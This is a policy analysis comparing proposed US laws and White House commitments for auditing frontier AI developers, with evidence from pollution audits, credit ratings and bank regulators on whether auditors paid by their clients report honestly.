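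In the usual IVO scheme, the developer picks a verifier from the licensed pool and pays its fee. The same would probably happen under the FRONTIER Act unless Congress told the regulator to assign verifiers. ARI's blueprint has the regulator assign one of its two verifiers.

The July bill would have restricted states less than the June draft. The foundation says it would take precedence over new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Illinois might have kept its yearly audit requirement, because it enacted it 17 days before the bill was introduced, while other states lost the chance to copy or improve it. For example, another state would probably have been unable to pass a law letting its attorney general read the full audit report.

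### Trahan's revision

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version.

The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. It would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, use IVOs to evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. But Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

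This combination relies heavily on the judgment of whoever decides whether to block a model. Suppose a verifier reports that a model gives real but modest help to someone building a weapon. With no binding standard, the official has to decide case by case how much help is too much. Supporters of government supervision want that flexibility while the science is unsettled. But the official here wouldn't have spent months inside the company, as a bank examiner would, and might have little information beyond the verifier's report. The developer would also find it hard to predict what would get a model blocked.

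### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a larger AI safety package, Targeted News Service reports. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would again conduct the evaluations, presumably for a fee from the developer. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

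Requiring approval changes what happens when the government is slow or short of staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can go on sale unless an official steps in, so an overworked agency lets risky models through. Under the MONITOR Act, a model cannot go on sale until the government approves it, so an overworked agency would delay releases and, under pressure from waiting companies, would be tempted to approve whatever the verifiers had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's policy proposal, which also has a checkpoint before release. The institute thinks the checkpoint will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

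Approval before release also comes too late for the invented case, in which engineers were already using the model internally. In September, Schiff seemed to have something closer to continuous oversight in mind. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and wanted a law requiring them at every company. An IVO could do this monitoring by stationing people inside developers all year, but a licence to release a model doesn't by itself require that.

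### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would have government do the testing itself. Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

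Government-run testing has been proposed in Congress before. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) proposed a "secure testing and evaluation program" whose stated purpose was to supply Congress with data for future oversight. The SAFE AI Act would instead use the results to decide whether a company may go ahead.

In the invented case, the evaluators would have had to test the new model before engineers started using it in April, so the manager could not have put it into use just by skipping the company's own test. It is less certain that they would have found out about the manager, because testing models is a different job from examining a company's decisions. But working in the building would have put them in a good position to hear about those decisions.

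The draft would also let CAISI control how fast companies develop AI. CAISI could make a developer set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs to a model's development. It could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check from hardware records, but limits on capabilities would be much harder to check because a company may not know how capable a model will be until after training.

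Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If OpenAI's models breached another company as they breached Hugging Face, the victim might no longer have to prove negligence. Dropping that requirement would remove one of the main obstacles to using insurance as a check on developers.

The bill's sponsors say it would include civil penalties and "due process" and reserve the emergency power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. In November, Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the text, so details may change.

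Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, six months after the first Illinois audits are due to begin. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop a model but would not have the evaluators best able to advise on whether to do so.

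| Proposal | Who examines? | Who selects and pays? | What could government order? | What happens to state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Probably the developer | Suspend a model's development or deployment | New state laws on audits, incidents and disclosure give way |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Probably the developer | Block a dangerous model | Stronger laws survive |
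| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Probably the developer | Refuse to approve a release | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government, with taxpayers paying unless Congress adds a levy | Block a model, halt it in an emergency, limit the pace of development | Stronger laws survive |

Because the SAFE AI Act would leave state law alone, a large developer could have federal evaluators in its offices and still have to hire a private auditor every year for Illinois. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law only if that law requires audits at least as strict as its own, and testing by government evaluators might not count as an audit. The result would resemble the mixed design that ARI wants, but without coordination between the federal and state requirements.

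### The White House asks for access

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece promoting the Obernolte and Trahan draft, calls the order an important step but argues that the country also needs a law.

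Thirty days is a reasonable time for testing a model but much too short for a serious review of a company, since a review at even the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels takes months. A review before release also does not cover models that the company uses only internally.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on developers. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, a developer would have good reason to wait for a sign that officials were satisfied. An informal approval system has the disadvantages of a formal one, such as delay, but gives the developer no deadline or right of appeal. The MONITOR Act could at least put a deadline and an appeal process in writing.

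### The accord of 29 September

The administration widened its requests on 29 September, when Trump hosted the major AI companies and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

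The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that they agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an external auditor to do the same, by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The December agreement names SpaceX in place of xAI.

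The companies will hire auditors in December but will not settle the control standards until January, so an auditor may have to sign a contract before anyone knows what it is supposed to check. A careful auditor could ask for a contract that lets it widen the work later, but a less careful one could agree to a narrow job and keep to it.

A promise to hire an auditor leaves most of the important questions open. Monitoring "model safety" could mean testing finished products, or it could include reviewing unreleased models and managers' decisions about them. An auditor who only tested finished products would miss the hypothetical case. The promise also doesn't specify whether the auditor reviews compliance, adequacy or both.

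Who receives the auditor's findings is just as important. They might go only to the company's managers, or also to its board, the task force or the public. If only the managers see them, the audit may help a company that wants to improve, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the company more. If they go to the task force, officials will learn things they couldn't easily demand under current law. Faisal reports that the task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, so this would also give the intelligence services information about private companies without the limits that a statute could impose.

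Missing the deadline carries no penalty. The public could quite easily see which companies had announced an auditor by 1 January, and a company that hadn't would be embarrassed. The public would find it much harder to tell whether a company had hired a good auditor and then refused to show it anything.

These audits will have fewer safeguards than those in Illinois, where the law sets rules on independence, access and publication. The accord's advantage is that it should produce auditors a year before Illinois requires them and 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect. Lawmakers could then learn from the audits, if the companies let them see how the audits went.

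The accord also carries out part of Leicht's plan, because the White House got the companies to agree without a law. But Leicht wanted evaluators permanently inside the companies and in direct contact with government, and a contract with an auditor guarantees neither.

### Who supports which design

One of OpenAI's top executives endorsed the FRONTIER Act's compulsory third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Fathom also backed the July bill. In a collection of endorsements from Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better than trying to write perfect, permanent rules.

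The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress shouldn't simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet and a market would attract the money and talent to develop them. Hadfield and Clark make a similar argument. For now, the best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

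The Institute for Security and Technology disagrees, arguing that OpenAI's policy proposal would require creating private assessors almost from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Both sides have a point, because inventing tests and running them are different work. The shortage of tests is a good reason to pay outside researchers to invent them, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose who runs them, since government could fund the research through grants or contracts and then use the resulting tests itself.

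Advocacy groups have focused on who sets the rules. On 16 September, a coalition ranging from Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published. The coalition asked for binding government standards, compulsory audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. It also asked that states remain free to go further than Congress. Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and creating a power to block models.

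The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the coalition's letter requested. It would set binding standards, require testing before internal use and leave stronger state laws in place, but government evaluators would provide the independent scrutiny instead of auditors. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the coalition's request on state law but lacks the standards that the coalition put first.

Anthropic's proposals don't put it clearly on the side of either government supervision or private audits. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for considerably more in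 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The evaluators inside companies could be officials, as in the SAFE AI Act, or private experts, as Leicht prefers.

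None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the same week, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January, and any unfinished bill would then have to be reintroduced.

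Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help bills that so far have mostly Democratic sponsors. Their majority also gives more influence to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a likely candidate to lead it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. But Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A bill based on private verifiers would be easier to reconcile with the accord than one based on government evaluators, because the companies should already have auditors by then. Congress could license those auditors and give them legal rights of access without asking the White House to abandon the accord.

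## Whether auditors paid by their clients report honestly

Critics of client-paid audits in other fields share Weil's worry that an auditor may soften its findings to keep a client. In carbon offsetting, the companies behind projects such as forest protection hire auditors to confirm that the projects cut emissions. Cynthia Giles, a former adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argues in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that a negative finding can be fatal to the auditor's business.

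Defenders answer that auditors have too much to lose by reporting dishonestly, since they could be sued and lose their reputation and licence. Carbon offset auditors also need accreditation from registries such as Verra. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* says it is a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how such audits work to think that auditors can't be independent of the companies that hire them. The incentives each side describes are real, and the dispute is about which is stronger.

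### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer skipped a safety test, and expects the developer to hire someone else if the report mentions it. The client brings in $300,000 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, so leaving out the finding is worth $1.5 million. But if anyone discovers the omission, the auditor loses its licence and all its clients. Reporting the finding is more profitable if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is more than $1.5 million.

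| | 40 clients | 5 clients | 5 clients, every audit rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from leaving out the finding | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Chance of getting caught | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Loss if caught | $60 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Expected loss | $3 million | $375,000 | $3.75 million |
| Better choice for the auditor | Honesty | Leaving it out | Honesty |

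If all clients are worth the same and lost business is the only penalty, a selfish auditor does better by reporting the skipped test when the chance of getting caught hiding it is greater than one divided by its number of clients. That threshold is 2.5% for an auditor with 40 clients and 20% for one with five, so if the chance is between the two, only the auditor with 40 clients should report. An auditor with only one client has nothing to lose by hiding the finding, because it would lose the client anyway if it reported honestly.

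A fine could make up the difference. At a 5% chance of getting caught, the fine for the auditor with five clients would have to exceed $22.5 million, on top of its lost business. That is three times what the whole business is worth, so the auditor would go bankrupt before paying it.

The model leaves out three factors. Some developers would keep an honest auditor, perhaps because firing one would look suspicious, which reduces the business an auditor loses by being honest. But a reputation for leniency might attract new clients. If only two or three auditors can do the work, the government may hesitate to revoke a licence, so an auditor caught reporting dishonestly could keep most of its business.

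The model also depends on auditors knowing when they are being dishonest. Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese blame poor offset audits partly on "an unconscious bias" in the client's favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). A penalty does less to deter an auditor who sincerely believes the generous interpretation. This kind of bias can more easily affect a judgement about whether a safeguard is adequate than a check on whether a test took place.

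### Accountants and their largest clients

The idea that an auditor with many clients has more to lose comes from DeAngelo's 1981 paper on accounting firms. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether the largest American firms were more lenient with their most important clients. Even a firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies that the firm audited. But local offices ran the audits, and the average client made up about 8% of an office's total.

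One study examined 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash in 1996. Auditors warned that 224 of them might not survive another year. Clients dislike this warning and often change auditors after receiving it. After accounting for financial health, an audit office's biggest clients were more likely than its other clients to receive the warning, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence on fees made auditors lenient. In a broader sample, the biggest clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported profits.

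This is the defenders' best evidence, and Reynolds and Francis attribute it to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation. But they assume that auditors report objectively on small clients, so their study couldn't detect a firm that was too lenient with all its clients. The threat of lawsuits was also unusually large. By their calculation, a claim for a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big accounting firms. It is much less clear that the victims of an AI accident could sue the auditor who approved the developer's practices.

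Later evidence is less favourable to the defenders. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, some American cities lost more competition between auditors than others. Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) used these differences to show that greater competition made bank loans more expensive for the auditors' clients. The effect was stronger for clients that were important to their auditor's income. Lenders apparently trust a company's accounts less when its auditor has more reason to please it. This is a problem for regulatory markets, which depend on competition between private regulators.

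### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of client-paid auditing took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have needed a yearly environmental audit. For the factories in the experiment, a private audit firm visited three times a year to measure pollution in the air and wastewater. The factory chose and paid the firm. The report went to both the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

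The scheme's rules included strong safeguards. The regulator certified each audit team and had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that would cost an estimated 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

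Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for these audits. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

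- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

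Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the rechecks were above it. Auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

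The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate matter readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This helps rule out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Auditors' honesty evidently depended a great deal on who hired them and who might check their work.

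Factories also polluted less under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution about six months after the last audits and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

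The number of factories meeting the legal limits barely rose. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

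### What a package can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment or the rechecks would have achieved alone.

Each part probably depended on the others. As with ARI's proposed fund, central payment alone would leave factories free to look for a lenient auditor. If colleges rechecked the readings but factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay without rechecks might just make cheating more profitable.

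Reported pollution under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when the bonus for accuracy began, while reports under the old rules stayed roughly level. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that rechecks also helped. Auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately after the colleges had unexpectedly rechecked one of their factories.

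According to 3ie (2019), which had supported the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for the wider scheme in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor an official can choose one. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks started colluding with the auditors.

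### Changing who pays

Studies of factory working conditions help to separate the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who chooses the auditor. Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to be audited for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. They compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories couldn't explain the results.

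Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5). Audit teams reported 4% fewer if a member had audited the factory before. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two.

These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. The comparison suggests that letting a company choose its auditor distorts reports more than having it pay for the audit. But nobody rechecked these factories, so the study can't show how many violations the auditors missed when the brand paid. Who paid also wasn't decided at random, although interviews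 gave the researchers no reason to think that brands based the decision on a factory's record.

Short and Toffel review a wider set of studies in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and find that auditors are also more lenient when they face more competition or can sell the client other services. An AI auditor could therefore be formally independent and still hope to win a profitable consulting contract from the developer.

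Credit ratings provide an unusually clean test of whether it matters who pays, because one agency changed who paid it while its main competitor didn't. Until July 1974, investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings of company bonds, while Moody's already charged the companies issuing the bonds. S&P then started charging the issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average before the change, but no different afterwards.

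S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. S&P raised ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was stronger, because the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is hard to explain by a general change in the economy, which would also have affected Moody's ratings.

But a higher rating isn't necessarily less honest. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. On this reading, the ratings rose because they contained more information, though less honest rating could also be part of the reason. An AI developer might likewise show more to an auditor it had chosen, but a law guaranteeing auditors access would reduce that advantage.

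More recent evidence comes from a market more like AI auditing, where auditors would have a few large clients and technically difficult work. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied bonds backed by mortgages and other loans. Rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after the researchers controlled for many measures of risk. This bias was larger for very complex deals, where outsiders would presumably have found it harder to spot an overly generous rating.

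Having someone other than the client pay an auditor can replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which investor-paid ratings were biased towards the investors' own positions. Similarly, if a government paid an AI auditor and wanted to announce that a new model was safe, the auditor might feel pressure to agree.

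### Remedies for a handful of AI clients

One experiment in one industry strongly supports combining random assignment, independent payment, rechecks and a bonus for accuracy. The evidence for changing only the payer is weaker, and the measured effects are modest. Licensing without regular checks has the least support. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports on a large scale even though the state licensed them and could revoke their licences. The studies of the PCAOB also support regular checks, since public inspection seems to improve auditors' work even when clients choose and pay them.

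South Korea has tried assigning auditors for much more complicated audits. A listed company chooses its own financial auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that this was associated with better financial reporting. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the system's results from 2020 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average at companies with an appointed auditor. It improved where the previous auditor had served for six years or more.

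A plausible explanation is that a new auditor knows less about the company but is also less attached to it, and that the greater independence outweighs the lost knowledge only when the previous auditor had grown too close to the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. Learning a frontier developer's systems would certainly take time.

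Assigning auditors can also raise costs. The average audit fee for listed Korean companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. New minimum audit hours caused some of the increase, but companies also complained that they had to pay whatever the appointed firm demanded. Gujarat avoided that problem by fixing the fee.

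Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something close to the first two parts of the Gujarat package. A central fund would choose and pay the assessors. In the model, this removes most of the assessor's $1.5 million gain from hiding a finding. Some of the gain would remain if the assessor hoped to sell the developer other services or if its staff wanted to work for the developer.

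Random assignment works less well with very few auditors, because a developer that knows it will get one of three firms has a reason to stay on good terms with all of them. With a single licensed auditor, developers could not shop for a lenient one, but government could hardly threaten to close the only auditor. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which promotes IVOs, leaves open whether there should be one IVO or a competitive market. It also accepts that competition suits voluntary checks better than the compulsory ones it calls for on catastrophic risks.

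Rechecks look more promising than the threat of lost business, which is too weak to deter an auditor when there are only five developers. With so few, government could recheck every audit. Rechecking only 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, would not be enough if developers still chose their auditors. Even if a recheck always exposed a hidden finding, an auditor with five equal clients would only break even by being honest, and one with two clients would need a 50% chance of getting caught to do so. If a second team rechecked all five audits and caught a hidden finding half the time, honesty would pay for the auditor with five clients, as the table's last column shows.

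A team that rechecks an audit would need the same access as the first team and no wish to work for the developer. In Gujarat, the colleges that rechecked factory audits weren't eligible to audit those factories themselves. Because so few AI experts are available, the same people might want to do both audits and rechecks.

Rechecks also work better for some questions than for others. Two teams looking for the missing safety test in the invented case should reach the same answer. They could honestly disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough, and a bonus for matching the recheck might teach auditors to guess what the other team will think. Gujarat's regulator had a legal limit for each pollutant and an agreed way to measure it, so its results apply much better to compliance reviews than to adequacy reviews.

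The Illinois act lacks the auditor certification and rotation that even Gujarat's old rules included. If Illinois could obtain the full reports and the evidence behind them, it could still recheck some audits, starting with simple questions such as whether a test took place.

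## Paying for oversight through industry fees and levies

A levy can make a developer pay for its own oversight without giving it a client's power over its examiners. The law sets the charge, and the public body that collects it decides who examines the company. The developer can complain or appeal, but it can't replace its examiners as it could a hired auditor, and it owes the money however harsh their findings are.

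### Three ways to calculate the bill

The law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover almost its whole budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. According to the Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the budget was $971.5 million, of which fees had to cover $818.8 million. Companies pay by the hour for work on their own licences and inspections, and annual fees cover the rest. Power reactors owed $527.6 million in annual fees, which the Commission divided equally among 95 reactors, at $5.554 million each. Storing spent fuel adds $325,000 per reactor.

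The hourly rate comes from dividing the cost of the staff who do this work, including their managers, support and offices, by the hours they spend on it:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours each) = $337 an hour

The rate was $318 a year earlier. The Commission says the main reason for the increase was the loss of about 121 staff, mostly through resignations. Nearly the same overheads were spread across fewer staff, so each hour cost more.

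The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges banks according to their size. Under its 2025 schedule, *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*, a bank with over $250 billion in assets makes two payments a year, each of $7.03 million plus about $27 for every million dollars of assets above $250 billion. A $1 trillion bank therefore pays about $55 million a year, and a $10 billion bank about $692,000. The larger bank pays about 80 times as much on 100 times the assets.

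The OCC adds a surcharge for banks with poor grades because troubled banks take more work to supervise. A grade of 3 adds 50% to the charge on a bank's first $250 billion of assets, and a grade of 4 or 5 adds 100%. The surcharge also means the agency doesn't lose income by giving a bad grade, as long as the bank stays under its supervision.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies a fee when they apply for approval and a yearly fee for each approved product. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) calculates these fees from a base of $1.434 billion set by law, plus $72 million for inflation and about $49 million for hiring and particular projects. Application fees have to supply 20% of the resulting $1.556 billion. The FDA expected the equivalent of 66.469 full applications, so it charged $4.68 million for each one that needed clinical data.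 The other 80% came from yearly fees of $442,213 per product. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fees are slightly lower, at $4.60 million and $416,857, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

The FDA and the nuclear regulator each set the total they will collect in fees, then divide it among the companies that have to pay. This matters for their independence because approving another drug does little to raise the FDA's revenue, even though most drug fees come from approved products. The new product mainly adds a fee payer to share the same total. Likewise, when the Palisades nuclear plant returned to service, every other reactor's annual fee fell by about $59,000.

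The OCC, by contrast, sets a rate and collects whatever that rate brings in, so it gains revenue when a bank joins and loses revenue when one leaves. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* cuts the main rates by 25%, which would reduce the $1 trillion bank's bill to about $41 million. The OCC had built up a large surplus, but it also says that lower rates will help attract new banks to the federal system. Charging less isn't improper, but there is a danger that a regulator competing for banks will also offer them easier supervision.

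### Washington Mutual and its regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was a federal agency that supervised savings institutions, known as thrifts. It received no money from Congress, and the OTS *Annual Report* for 2007 shows that 90% of its income came from assessments on thrifts and their holding companies. Total revenue rose from $169.4 million in 2003 to $242.8 million in 2007.

An American lender could change regulators by changing its charter, the licence that makes it a thrift or another kind of bank. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS in spring 2007. *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008) reports that Countrywide had felt pressured by its previous regulators and that the OTS promised it more flexible oversight. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers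 and avoided actions that might make a bank take its fees to another regulator.

Washington Mutual was the largest institution the OTS supervised, with about $300 billion in assets. Senator Carl Levin said at a hearing that it supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's budget (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 2010). That share of the OTS's 2007 revenue would be roughly $29 million to $36 million.

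OTS examiners did find the bank's problems. In 2004 they saw that the bank paid loan officers for the number of loans they made, regardless of quality, and recommended a change. The OTS closed the matter when the bank promised to redesign its pay system. A year later, examiners found that the bank hadn't done so and asked again. The bank still hadn't fixed it in 2008. Every year from 2004 to 2008, examiners also criticised how the bank checked borrowers, and each time it promised to improve.

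The OTS could have fined the bank or ordered it to stop, but took no enforcement action on these criticisms until 2008. When it lowered the bank's grade from 2 to 3 that February, its own policy required a public agreement to correct the problems, but it accepted a private promise from the bank's board. It took its first formal enforcement action on 7 September, 18 days before it closed the bank.

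The director of the OTS called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in a 2007 email about a lunch with him. Levin argued that the OTS had forgotten that it worked for the American people, and that the bank's fees may have been part of the reason. A later staff report from the same subcommittee found that the agency had long promoted the interests of the firms it regulated, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. The bank's risk managers were surprised at how gently the agency treated it.

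The fees probably don't explain everything. The examiner in charge wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging", because the bank's practices hadn't yet caused it serious losses. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that regulators of other large institutions had also noticed weak risk management before the crisis but had not acted forcefully while the institutions looked financially strong. Inspectors general also criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), Washington Mutual's secondary regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

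Still, the FDIC was tougher at the end, and it had a financial reason to be. It insured the bank's deposits from a fund of about $45 billion, which the failure of a $300 billion bank could have emptied. It spent more than a month trying to persuade the OTS to lower the bank's grade to 4, then lowered it itself, and the OTS followed the same day. This is an argument for a second examiner whose income doesn't depend on the company and who loses something if the company fails.

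After the financial crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and required its work to move to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) by July 2011, according to HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling of OTS*. This left banks with one fewer choice of regulator, but they can still leave the federal system, and the OCC refunds part of their fee if they leave early enough.

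### Drug fees and deadlines

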